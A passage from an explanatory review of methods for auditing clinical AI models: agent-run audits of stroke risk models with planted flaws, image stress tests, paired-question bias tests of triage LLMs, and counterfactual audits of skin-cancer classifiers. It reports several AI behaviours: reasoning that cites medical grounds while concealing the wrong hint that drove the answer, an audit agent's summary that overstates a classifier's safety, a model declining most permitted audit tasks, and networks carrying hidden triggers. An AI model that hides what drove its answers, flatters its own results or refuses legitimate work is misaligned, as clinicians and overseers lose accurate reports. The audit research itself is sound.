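To reverse a risk factor, they subtracted twice its effect. If drowsiness adds 0.9 to the log-odds, subtracting 1.8 leaves −0.9.

Astra audited every model three times. It could not see the model's internals or any patient's record, but it could write code that ran the model on invented patients and analysed the predictions. A typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 rounds of code. Liu and Yang made sure that error messages would not reveal the flaw, and they found no attempt to look inside a model in any of the 1,219 rounds. They set the scoring rules before the first audit and had a program apply them.

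Each audit produced a surrogate model, which Liu and Yang compared with the original model on the later patients. The mean R² was 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a surrogate that an analyst had fitted. The average error was 0.126 in log-odds, enough to change a risk of 20% to 22%. The fit was worst for the neural networks, where the average error would change 20% to 25%.

Astra's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's. The analyst's formula had the same structure for every model and included only two combinations of inputs, so it could not capture most of the planted subgroups. Some of Astra's advantage therefore probably comes from using more terms. Few people could take in 128 terms, so a surrogate of that length is more useful for testing a description of the model than for explaining the model to a doctor.

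Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on one logistic regression model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder (difficulty judging where things are). That effect was 0.29, while the other reversed effects were at least 0.44. The three runs on each model always gave the same result, so the score is effectively 23 of 24 models, with a 95% interval from 80% to 99%.

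Liu and Yang wrote a script to look for the flaws, and it found all 24. They knew which kinds to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors, whereas Astra had to supply that medical knowledge itself. Astra's instructions did describe the three kinds of flaw (wrong directions, steps and subgroups), but did not mention that any had been planted. The flaws were large, and the preprint tested only one language model on one public dataset, which Astra may have known about. The study does not show how often Astra would find small flaws or kinds its instructions did not describe, such as the flat stretch in the pneumonia model's heart-rate graph.

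### Long lists of smaller problems

Astra reported 1,132 problems, including the planted ones. Liu and Yang used a program to check these reports against the models. For instance, a reported step passed if the average prediction jumped by at least 0.25 in log-odds across the reported cut-off. Liu and Yang had expected at most one report in ten to fail, but 655 of the 1,089 they could check (60%) failed. They then sorted the failures into categories they drew up after seeing the results.

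| Reported problem | Passed | Real but too small | True of some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but had little effect. The remaining 164, or 15% of the checkable reports, described something the program could not find in the model. Some of these may be true only of a particular patient Astra invented.

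Reports of wrong directions did worst. Of the 22 that passed, at least 21 were about planted flaws, because Astra identified the planted reversal in 21 runs. A doctor would probably take reports of this kind more seriously than the others, because they are claims that the model contradicts medical knowledge.

The length of the list depended heavily on the kind of model. Astra listed an average of 1.5 problems per run for logistic regression and 22.5 for the explainable boosting machines. Boosting machines and boosted trees divide each measurement at cut-offs, so their predictions always move in steps. Someone who knows this would expect a long list and could set most of it aside, but a doctor who doesn't might conclude that the model is badly broken.

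### How often an alarm means a serious flaw

A hospital with little time might check only the first problem on each list. In 68 of the 72 runs on flawed models, that problem was the planted flaw. In 6 of the 24 runs on clean models, the first problem passed the program's check. The chance that such an alarm reflects a serious flaw depends on how common serious flaws are. Suppose one model in ten has a flaw like the planted ones, and auditors examine 1,000 models.

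| | Seriously flawed | Clean | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| First problem passes the check | 94 | 225 | 319 |

A first problem that passes the check points to a serious flaw in 94 of 319 cases, about 30%. Without the check, the figure would be about 11%, hardly better than picking a model at random, because Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. In the study itself, where three-quarters of the models had a planted flaw, the figure with the check was about 90%. The 30% is a rough estimate because the rate for clean models comes from only eight models.

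The other 225 alarms would describe real features of the models, because a problem passes only if the program finds it in the model. They would not be false in the usual sense, and someone would have to judge whether they matter. A "clean" model is one in which Liu and Yang planted nothing, but if it was trained on data from real patients, it could still contain its own version of the asthma pattern, or of the unexplained jumps in the pneumonia model's age graph.

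### Unexpected relationships in later patients

Astra also listed relationships in the clean models that doctors would not expect from medical knowledge, a median of 58 per run. Liu and Yang merged duplicates and removed established risk factors, which left 601 relationships. They tested each one on the patients who joined the trial later, adjusting for the other inputs. Only 68 (11%) held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs.

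A conventional regression scan of the training data produced a shorter list of 101 relationships, of which 28 held. Keeping only the relationships that also hold in the training data makes the comparison fairer and raises Astra's rate to 33% and the scan's to 30%. When each relationship is counted once per outcome, 19 of Astra's passed both tests, and the scan also found 16 of these. Astra's own estimates of which relationships would hold predicted this only weakly, with an AUC of 0.66.

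These results are consistent with the good fit of the surrogates. A flexible model learns some of the noise in its training data, and a faithful description of the model includes that noise. Testing on later patients removes much of the noise, but a pattern that comes from how hospitals treat patients, as the asthma pattern may have, would still pass this test as long as the treatment stayed the same.

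### Reading weights or running calculations

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported in a blog post that GPT-6 Astra could identify what small networks do by reading their raw weights. Critics objected that the post did not separate this from the ability to analyse a network by writing and running code. The difference matters to hospitals because a vendor may refuse to release the weights.

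In an earlier study, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested the two abilities separately. They trained networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and planted a relationship in some of them, usually between risk and made-up laboratory values, so that medical knowledge would not help. The table shows how often Astra recovered the relationship.

| Weights in the network | Reads weights, no calculator | Calculator and weights | Calculator and predictions only |
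|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 | not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Without a calculator, Astra could not work through the larger networks. In the failed runs, it calculated how the risk changed around one average patient and assumed the same linear relationship held for everyone else. With a calculator, seeing the weights made no measurable difference. In the stroke study, too, seeing the weights of the two clean neural networks barely improved the surrogates (R² 0.951 with the weights, 0.947 without).

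The wording of the system instruction also affected whether Astra attempted the tasks. When the instruction said only to answer the user's request, Astra declined 17 of 21 tasks that asked it to find or repair a fault without a calculator. One reason it gave was that one must choose a reference before judging whether a group's risk differs from what their other characteristics imply. This is correct, since the expected risk of 27% in the example of the woman with visual loss assumes that the effects are additive. When a longer instruction told Astra to choose a reasonable reference and state it, Astra attempted all 24 tasks. Someone who saw only the refusals might have concluded that the audit was impossible.

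One of these audits involved a fault in the labels. Liu and Yang simulated a hospital that fails to record many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying patients home. A network trained on these records underestimated the group's risk. With a calculator, Astra found the group in all six runs, including three in which it had no access to the weights. It raised one false alarm in six runs on a network with correct labels. A script found the group in under a second but put the age boundary at 70 instead of 65. Neither could have explained the low risk from the network alone, so the auditor would have to ask someone who knows how the hospital records deaths.

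Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tested another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, on small networks that decide whether a radiotherapy planning request needs a physicist's attention. Four written rules determine the correct decision. Given the rules and the weights, but no calculator, Claude named the planted flaw in 16 of 18 networks, but it cleared only two of five healthy networks without the researchers forcing an answer.

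Claude was given up to 150 queries instead of the weights. It found the flaw in all five networks it tested that had a hidden rule or a shifted threshold, taking two to three minutes per network. It did worse on hidden triggers. Three networks had learned to approve requests with a missing structure when the volume of the treatment target was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Only about one in 400 of the study's random requests fits this description, so 150 queries could easily miss the trigger. Claude found the trigger in one of the three networks, and the range it reported was 4.5 times too wide.

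A test that compared the networks' decisions on about 400,000 requests with the rules separated every flawed network from the healthy ones in less than a second. Auditors cannot check a risk model this way because no rulebook gives the correct probability that a stroke patient will die.

### Simulated lighting, blur and zoom

An auditor can test an image model by altering the whole picture, since a photograph has no named inputs to change. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, an agent that does this. The user describes where a hospital or clinic will use the model, and two instances of a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then debate which performance measures and alterations suit that setting. They choose from 22 alterations, including changes in brightness, blur, rotation and JPEG compression. The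 software applies the chosen alterations to a sample of labelled images and measures how much the model's performance falls. The language model then writes a report with advice on retraining. An audit takes less than ten minutes and costs about 50 cents.

Kuhn and Buettner tried the agent on a prize-winning melanoma classifier, telling it that rural clinics would use the classifier with smartphone cameras. Modest changes in brightness reduced the share of melanomas the classifier detected from 59% to 47%. In its summary, the agent said that under typical clinic lighting the model "would miss every third melanoma". In fact, the model missed 53% of melanomas after the change in brightness, and 41% even before it. The measurement was useful, but a clinician who read only the summary would have thought the model safer than it was.

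The agent also predicted that the classifier would perform poorly on lesions that are off-centre or far from the camera. On a second collection of photographs, with uneven lighting and off-centre lesions, the classifier's AUC was more than 15% lower. Kuhn and Buettner regard this as confirmation. However, the two collections differ in many ways, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one of the predicted weaknesses.

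They also trained networks on images altered as the agent recommended, and tested them on images from other hospitals or clinics. They compared these alterations with AutoAugment, a standard set designed for everyday photographs. These are the results for one network, ResNet-50. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of diseased samples and the share of healthy samples that the network classifies correctly.

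| Test images | Measure | No alterations | AutoAugment | Agent's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node slides | Balanced accuracy | 87.1% | 91.8% | 95.3% |
| Chest X-rays | AUC | 0.748 | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Skin lesions | AUC | 0.787 | 0.748 | 0.823 |

The agent's advice clearly helped this network on slides and skin lesions. On chest X-rays, its advantage over AutoAugment was at most 0.007 for any of the four networks Kuhn and Buettner tested. They did not compare the agent with an engineer who knows how laboratories stain slides and might have chosen similar alterations without an audit. They report that the agent chose exactly the performance measures a specialist would recommend, but they checked this against the same published guidelines they had written into its instructions.

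Kuhn and Buettner acknowledge that simulated changes cannot cover everything that happens in a clinic. None of the 22 alterations adds a ruler to a photograph or a chest drain to an X-ray, so a model that relied on either could pass the audit.

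## Testing medical language models with paired questions

A language model has no named inputs to vary, but an auditor can ask it about the same case twice, changing one detail, and compare the answers. For example, the auditor might describe a 47-year-old man with a fever, once as Black and once as white, and ask how urgently a doctor should see him. If the answers differ consistently over many such pairs, the changed word must be responsible, because the rest of the text is identical.

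### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose an auditor asks a model about 1,000 cases in two versions, A and B, and the model rates each version as urgent or not urgent.

| | B urgent | B not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A urgent | 465 | 65 | 530 |
| A not urgent | 35 | 435 | 470 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The model rates 53% of the A versions as urgent and 50% of the B versions. Both versions describe the same 1,000 patients, so the answers can be compared pair by pair. The two answers agree in 900 pairs, and only the other 100 can show which way the changed detail pushes the model. If the detail had no effect, about 50 of the 100 would go each way, with a standard deviation of √100/2 = 5. The actual split of 65 to 35 is three standard deviations from that, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. This is called McNemar's test. If the percentages came from two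 separate groups of 1,000 patients, the difference would be only 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change even when the question does not. An auditor therefore needs to repeat identical questions to measure how often this happens. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five models on 9,346 pairs of emergency cases, swapping the patient's gender within each pair. The cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of visits to a Boston emergency department. The models rated urgency on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). Gemini 3 Flash changed its rating in 11.7% of pairs, compared with 0.4% when the same question was repeated.

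The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Nemotron 3 Super changed its rating in 43.8% of pairs, but it rated the woman less urgent almost as often as the man (a ratio of 0.92 to 1). DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. Nemotron's changes could come largely from instability, which is a problem for every patient, while DeepSeek's put women at a disadvantage.

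Some auditors turn off the model's random choice of words, as *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) did. Each prompt then has a single answer, but in a borderline case any small change in wording may still alter it. That study added a phrase about matters such as the patient's insurance or housing and compared the answer with the one given without the phrase. Adding an irrelevant phrase of the same length, such as one about the day of the week, would show how much of the change comes merely from adding text.

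### Which detail to change, and when the answer should change

Changing only one detail between paired questions is hard. Young and Matthews had to invent first names for their patients because the database contains none. They drew each replacement name from a pool matching the patient's recorded race, since a name that suggested both a different gender and a different race would have mixed up the two effects. They also left out obstetric cases and did not pair 22 others that made sense for only one sex.

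Other details about a patient can convey the same information as an explicit label, such as race or gender, after the label is removed. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 indirect details about patients, each in a positive and a negative form, and found that these also led to discriminatory triage. An audit that only swapped race and gender would have missed this.

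Some differences in a model's answers are medically justified. Abdominal pain may call for a pregnancy test in a young woman but not in a young man. A doctor may reasonably admit a homeless patient whose wound needs a clean dressing every day but send home a housed patient with the same wound. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, recommended transfer more often for uninsured patients and estimated a lower need for pain medication for women. The transfer recommendations might reflect what a hospital would do for someone who cannot pay, whether or not that is fair, but the lower pain medication estimates are much harder to defend. A program can count both differences, but deciding which is acceptable takes medical and ethical judgement.

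One way to address this is to tell the model which factors to consider. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias* instructed its models to rate only clinical severity and to ignore race, language, insurance and housing. A changed rating then goes against the instruction, even if a doctor could think of a reason for the change.

### Thirty-two descriptions of the same patient

The best-known test of this kind appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), Mahmud Omar and his co-authors gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic. They presented each case with 32 patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income, and more often recommended no further tests for those described as having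 a low income. They also directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ more often to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that these differences did not match what doctors would recommend. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that LGBTQIA+ groups were recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as other groups.

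An earlier, smaller version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), used 500 cases written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 23 labels and an unlabelled control. Two doctors reviewed 200 of the cases, and fewer than 5% needed changes. For each version of a case, the models answered multiple-choice questions about urgency, further tests, where to treat the patient, and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

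All nine models gave significantly different answers to the mental health question for some groups. Only two did so for urgency, and the increases were 3% or less. Calling the models biased therefore covers both large effects on one decision and very small ones on another.

The 2024 version compared each group with the control as if the two contained different patients, which loses the main advantage of pairing. The 23 labels, four questions and nine models also allow 828 comparisons, of which about 41 would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. According to *AI health literacy*, the results published in 2025 remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

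In *New Model, Old Risks?*, the same group (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) later tested GPT-5 on 500 cases that doctors had checked, each with 32 labels and a control. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, it recommended a mental health assessment in every case, whatever the patient's medical problem. GPT-4o had recommended one in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

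In a second experiment, the researchers inserted one made-up medical detail into each case. GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the false detail in 65% of runs, and GPT-4o in 53%. Adding a cautionary prompt reduced the rate to 7.67%. A hospital's instructions can evidently matter more than its choice between the two models, so an audit needs to use the prompt the hospital will use.

Most researchers who look for such differences find them. Young and Matthews cite *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), a review of 24 studies in which more than 90% reported gender bias and a similar share reported racial bias. With thousands of pairs, a test can detect very small differences, so a hospital learns more from how large the differences are and which decisions they affect than from whether they exist.

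### Sixty runs on the same 120 patients

Some developers have several copies of a language model discuss a case before deciding, in the hope that the copies will correct one another's mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether discussion also removes bias. They took 120 cases from MIMIC-IV-ED and made five versions of each by describing the patient as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or by not mentioning race.

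Each team had five copies of the same model. The copies first answered separately, then revised their answers over two rounds after reading other copies' answers, and a final step combined the five answers into one decision. The researchers compared four arrangements. In the first, every copy read the answers of all the others. In the second, the copies formed a ring and read those of their two neighbours. In the third, they formed a chain and read only those of the copy before them. In the fourth, one copy read the answers of all the others, and the others read only that copy's answers. Five models in four arrangements made 20 teams, and each team worked through every case three times.

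In 57 of the 60 runs, the average decision was more urgent for the Black version of the patients than for the white version. In the other three, there was no difference. The gaps were small, ranging from 0.019 to 0.069 of a level on the five-level scale when averaged over each team's three runs. In the team with the largest gap, the decision was more urgent for the Black version in 35 of about 360 pairs and for the white version in 10.

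The count of 57 out of 60 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the runs were not independent. If each run were a separate coin toss, the chance of 57 results all pointing the same way would be about one in 72 quadrillion. But all 60 runs used the same 120 patients, and each model took part in 12 of the runs. If the sample happened to contain a few borderline cases in which the word "Black" tips these models towards greater urgency, those cases would affect every run. Repeating a run shows how much the result depends on random word choice, but not whether other patients would give the same result.

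A standard formula expresses how much information correlated results contain:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of runs and ρ is the correlation between any two runs, or how closely their results would rise and fall together if the researchers drew new sets of 120 patients. The 60 runs are equivalent to about nine independent runs if the correlation is 0.1, and about two if it is 0.5. Nobody knows the real correlation because there was only one set of patients.

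Counting models instead of runs gives a more cautious estimate. All five models favoured the same direction, which would happen by chance one time in 16. Even this figure overstates the evidence, because the models were given the same patients and were probably trained on much of the same text.

Counting patients would be better than counting pairs. When every copy of Llama read all the others, the decision differed in 14 pairs, and all 14 were more urgent for the Black version. But each patient appears three times, so the 14 pairs could come from as few as five patients or as many as 14. The chance of five patients all going the same way would again be one in 16, while for 14 it would be one in 8,192. An analyst could settle this by averaging each patient's results over the runs and then resampling the patients many times to see how much the gap varies. Wang and colleagues present their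 figures as descriptive and base their claim on the consistent direction across models. Models also rated Black patients as more urgent in Omar's study, and this finding by other researchers using other cases is better evidence than further repeats would be.

The case of a 47-year-old man with a history of cardiac arrest and a fever two days after a medical procedure shows how discussion can hide a difference. For the white version, all five copies of Qwen3 chose level 3. For the Black version, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3, but those two switched to level 2 after reading the other copies' answers. Both groups ended in complete agreement, one level apart, so someone who saw only one of the discussions would have no reason to object to it.

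The test does not establish which version got the wrong level. In the 60 cases where the researchers could compare the models' decisions with the urgency recorded by the hospital, the models were about equally accurate for both versions. Most of the models tended to rate patients less urgent than the hospital had, so moving some Black patients up a level brought them closer to the recorded level. A hospital that compared only a model's accuracy for each group would have missed this difference. Young and Matthews found something similar with DeepSeek. Its ratings matched later hospital admissions almost equally well for women and men, although within pairs it rated the woman less urgent far more often than the man.

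Wang and colleagues also tried to close the gap. Telling the final step to ignore race, or removing race from its text, changed the gap by about 0.02 at most, presumably because the five answers it combined already contained the difference. Warning every copy about its own possible bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams. They recommend giving each copy a different version of the patient, and report that this reduced the gap by 67% to 94% when all the copies read one another's answers. However, such a team makes only one decision per patient, so the figure describes the disagreement that remains between two of its members. Leaving race out of the text for every copy is simpler, makes this gap zero by definition, and hardly affected accuracy in their comparison.

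### Altered exam questions

Paired questions can also test whether a model works out the answer to an exam question or recognises the question from its training data. In *Fidelity of medical reasoning in large language models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A model that could work out the answer should then choose the new option. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, reporting that every model became substantially less accurate, which they take as a sign of pattern matching.

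That conclusion may be too strong, because the altered question is also harder. The model can answer the original by seeing that one option fits best, but in the altered version it has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong. Giving both versions to doctors would show how much of the drop comes from the format.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used 150 MedQA exam questions to test six models, asking them to make the smallest plausible clinical change to a case that would make a different answer correct. A model that knows why an answer is right should often be able to do this, although writing a new case is a different skill from choosing an option. The best model, MedGemma 27B, answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly but succeeded at only 63.3% of the changes. Software judged all the results and no clinician checked its judgments, so the true success rate could be higher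 or lower than 63.3%.

The same study put six demographic descriptions in front of each question. Of 5,400 answers, 1,097 (20.3%) differed from the answer to the same question without a description. FairMedQA, a set of 4,806 question pairs made from 801 cases, measures accuracy instead. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that the accuracy of twelve models on FairMedQA differed by 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups. These two kinds of figure are not comparable, because answers can change without affecting overall accuracy. If a label turns ten right answers in 100 into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, 20% of the answers have changed but accuracy has not.

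### Who writes the questions and who grades the answers

A paired test, like the standard tests that Alber's corrupted models passed, covers only what its designers thought to ask about. Some researchers therefore ask clinicians and other specialists to write questions that are likely to bring out harmful answers. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases in large language models* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes EquityMedQA, a collection of seven sets of such questions, some written by people and others generated by a language model. A question may, for example, be based on a false belief about biological differences between races, to test whether the model corrects it.

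Doctors, specialists in health equity and members of the public rated the answers. The researchers concluded that raters with different backgrounds notice biases that a narrower group might miss. This supports involving experts, but it also means that the number of answers judged biased depends partly on who rates them.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations, each with its own list of scoring criteria written by doctors. Each criterion adds or subtracts points. Suppose the criteria for a question about chest pain give 10 points for advising the patient to call an ambulance and 5 for asking when the pain began, and subtract 5 for recommending an unnecessary drug. An answer that advises calling an ambulance but recommends the drug gets 10 − 5 = 5 of 15 possible points, or 33%.

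A language model, GPT-4.1, checks whether an answer meets each criterion. OpenAI found that it agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another. That makes it a reasonable substitute for one doctor, but doctors often disagree about such criteria, so small differences between two models' scores may mean little. GPT-4.1 may also miss the same errors that the models it grades tend to make, especially if they come from the same company.

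In a study by Afolabi and colleagues, five doctors and ten laypeople rated three models' answers to 30 health questions that members of the public had posted online. The doctors agreed with one another only moderately, but they distinguished between the models more than the laypeople, who gave all three similar ratings. They could judge whether an answer was accurate, complete and logical, but not whether a model's explanation was faithful, because the text does not show this.

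### Checking a model's stated reasons

Asking a model to explain its answer is easier than testing it with paired questions, but the explanation may leave out what determined the answer. A model produces its explanation in the same way as any other text. Many models write out their reasoning without being asked, and doctors may rely on it. To test for such omissions, researchers add a cue to the question, check whether the answer changes, and then look for the cue in the stated reasoning.

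Afolabi and colleagues did this with 100 MedQA questions, adding a line that named one option as correct. When the line named the right option, the models almost always chose it. The table shows the results when it named a wrong one.

| | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 27% | 74% | Almost none |
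| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 17% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 15% | 85% | Almost none |

Most of the explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini therefore gave medical reasons for an answer the models would not have chosen without the hint. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time but followed it just as often. In a hospital, a referral letter with a mistaken diagnosis might mislead a model in the same way, although the researchers tested only explicit hints. A model trained to follow instructions may also treat such a hint as reliable information from the user.

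Not every cue had an effect. The researchers also showed the models three example questions whose correct answer was always option B. When B was wrong in the test question, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned the pattern, which is unsurprising given how little it affected the answers.

A third experiment tested whether the models' answers depended on the facts they cited. Each model quoted the parts of the question that supported its reasoning, and the researchers blanked these out one at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. The other facts may still have mattered, because clues can overlap, like the two words in the discharge example.

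In Afolabi and colleagues' tests, removals slightly lowered average accuracy for all three models, so they did more harm than good overall. The paper reports that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them, but this is misleading because it measured improvement among the questions a model had first got wrong (only eight for ChatGPT) and harm among those it had first got right (92 for ChatGPT).

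Researchers also disagree about what it means when an explanation omits the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful. In tests on non-medical questions, many of the explanations that omitted a hint were faithful according to other measures, including more than half of them for some models. Models also mentioned the hint much more often when allowed to write more, up to 90% in some settings. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an alternative test, which is to edit the model's reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If corrupting the reasoning does not change the answer, the model probably did not depend on that reasoning.

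Wang and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with two models that had to give a reason for every answer. In 62 of 720 pairs, the models' team decision differed between the Black and white versions of the patient. None of the 1,983 reasons the models wrote in those discussions mentioned race. Each copy of a model saw only one version of the patient, so it could give a reason such as the fever, which is true of both versions and does not explain why they were treated differently. A doctor reading the explanation would not see the difference without comparing the two decisions.

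### Looking for the cause of a difference

Once a pair of questions reveals a difference, further pairs can narrow down what triggers it. When Young and Matthews changed each patient's first name and gender together, both Gemini and DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent more often than the man. When they changed only the gender, DeepSeek still rated the woman less urgent more often, by a ratio of 1.57 to 1, but Gemini's ratio was exactly even, so the two models had shown the same pattern for different reasons.

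They also tried removing the patient's name, age and gender. Gemini then changed its rating in only 0.5% of pairs, about as often as when it received the same question twice. This was expected, since the two versions were now nearly identical. DeepSeek's ratio became even, but it rose to 1.25 when they put the patient's age back. They conclude that age explains the remaining difference, which is puzzling because swapping a patient's gender should leave the age the same in both versions. Chance or leftover gendered wording could also explain the difference.

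When the models were asked to reason step by step, all five agreed less well with the hospital's own ratings, and four changed their rating in more pairs. Results from one prompt may therefore not hold for another, even with the same model and patients.

Paired questions don't show how a model came to treat patients differently. DeepSeek may have copied the habits of doctors and nurses from its training data, since Young and Matthews cite research showing that emergency departments underestimate how urgently women need care. But they also cite a study in which Black patients received less urgent ratings than comparable white patients, and the models in *Disparity Laundering* did the opposite. Those models may have learned a link between race and severe illness from medical texts, or their developers may have trained them to avoid discrimination and overcorrected. Either cause would produce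 the same answers to the paired questions. To tell them apart, an auditor would need the training data or copies of the model from before and after its final stages of training.

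## Altered images interpreted by dermatologists

An auditor who asks a language model paired questions has to choose which words to change. Similarly, someone who pastes a letter onto an X-ray to test a model already suspects that letters affect its output. A generative model can search for the change instead. Given a photograph of a mole and a classifier, it makes one version that the classifier scores as more benign and another that it scores as more malignant, while keeping the rest of the picture much the same. Researchers call these versions counterfactuals, and a person then has to identify what differs between them.

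In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used this method on five skin-cancer classifiers and had two dermatologists describe the differences. The team included all three researchers from the COVID-19 X-ray study. They first tried three kinds of heat map, but learned little except that the lesion probably mattered. A mole's darkness, colours and pattern occupy the same pixels, so a map that marks those pixels cannot show which of the three affects the score.

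### What the generator learns to do

DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, explains the method in detail. The classifier f stays fixed. The generator G takes a photograph x and a target score c, and returns an altered photograph G(x, c). Training reduces the sum of three penalties:

L = L_real + 3 L_rec + L_score

L_real is low when a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish altered photographs from real ones. L_score measures how far the classifier's score s for the altered photograph is from the target:

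L_score = c ln(c/s) + (1−c) ln((1−c)/(1−s))

Suppose the classifier gives a mole a score of 0.82 and the target is 0.05. If the generator returns the photograph unchanged, the penalty is 1.44. If it returns an altered version that scores 0.08, the penalty is 0.007.

L_rec keeps the altered photograph close to the original:

L_rec = |x − G(x, f(x))| + |x − G(G(x, c), f(x))|

The bars stand for the pixel-by-pixel difference between two pictures. The first term penalises any change when the target is the score the photograph already has. The second penalises the generator if it cannot turn the altered photograph back into the original. Neither term compares the altered photograph with the original directly, so a large change incurs little penalty if the generator can undo it. The inventors of the method gave L_rec a weight of 100. DeGrave lowered this to 3, judging by eye when the changes became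 visible.

The sum allows the generator to change several features at once, and it can also change features that have no effect on the score. In the original method, the discriminator received the target score, which encouraged the generator to make "malignant" versions resemble real photographs with malignant scores in every respect. The team stopped giving the discriminator this score. To test the change, they trained a classifier on photographs without red dots, then added a red dot to every melanoma photograph used to train the generators. The new type of generator left the dot unchanged, while the original type altered it, which would have wrongly suggested that the classifier relied on the dot.

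This is good evidence that the revision fixed the problem for one conspicuous artefact, but weaker evidence that it did so for features that are hard to separate, such as a lesion's darkness and its pattern.

### Five classifiers, 960 pairs of pictures

Training a generator in this way requires the classifier's weights, because the generator has to learn which pixel changes affect the score. Some developers refused to share theirs. The team obtained the networks of two smartphone apps by unpacking their Android files.

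| Classifier | Origin | Training photographs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Copy of a well-known 2017 research model | Ordinary and dermoscopic |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Research model; a later version has European approval | Ordinary |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Unknown |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Smartphone app | Unknown |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 competition | Dermoscopic |

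Dermoscopic photographs are taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. The researchers used 20,260 of them from the ISIC 2019 collection and 889 ordinary photographs from the Fitzpatrick17k collection. All showed melanomas or harmless lesions that resemble them. The team trained ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and collection, and each took between a week and a month to train.

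The dermatologists' task used 100 dermoscopic and 92 ordinary photographs. A photograph qualified only if the altered versions for all five classifiers fell on the correct sides of the decision threshold and neither dermatologist saw obvious artefacts in them. This selection makes the classifiers easier to compare, but the results cover only photographs on which every generator worked well.

The two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, worked separately. They saw the benign and malignant versions of each image side by side, without knowing which was which or which classifier the pair came from. They said which version looked more like melanoma and listed the differences. For the first 100 pairs, they used their own words. The team then merged similar descriptions, such as "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines", into a list that the dermatologists could choose from or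 add to. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

A feature's score in a given direction is the share of all readings in which a dermatologist noted it in that direction. Suppose two dermatologists each read 100 pairs, and one sees more brown spots in the malignant version 30 times and the other 20 times. The score is 50 of 200 readings, or 25%. If they see more brown spots in the benign version 8 and 6 times, the score for that direction is 7%. Because 25% is more than twice 7%, the team would list brown spots as pointing towards malignancy for that classifier. If the second score were 15%, the team would list the direction as varying.

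These percentages do not measure how strongly a feature affects the classifier. A feature can score low because few photographs contain it, the generator rarely changes it, or the change is hard to see.

### Sound signs and doubtful ones

A darker lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier and both kinds of photograph, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. The table lists this and other prominent features.

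| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Medical view |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic photographs | Accepted sign |
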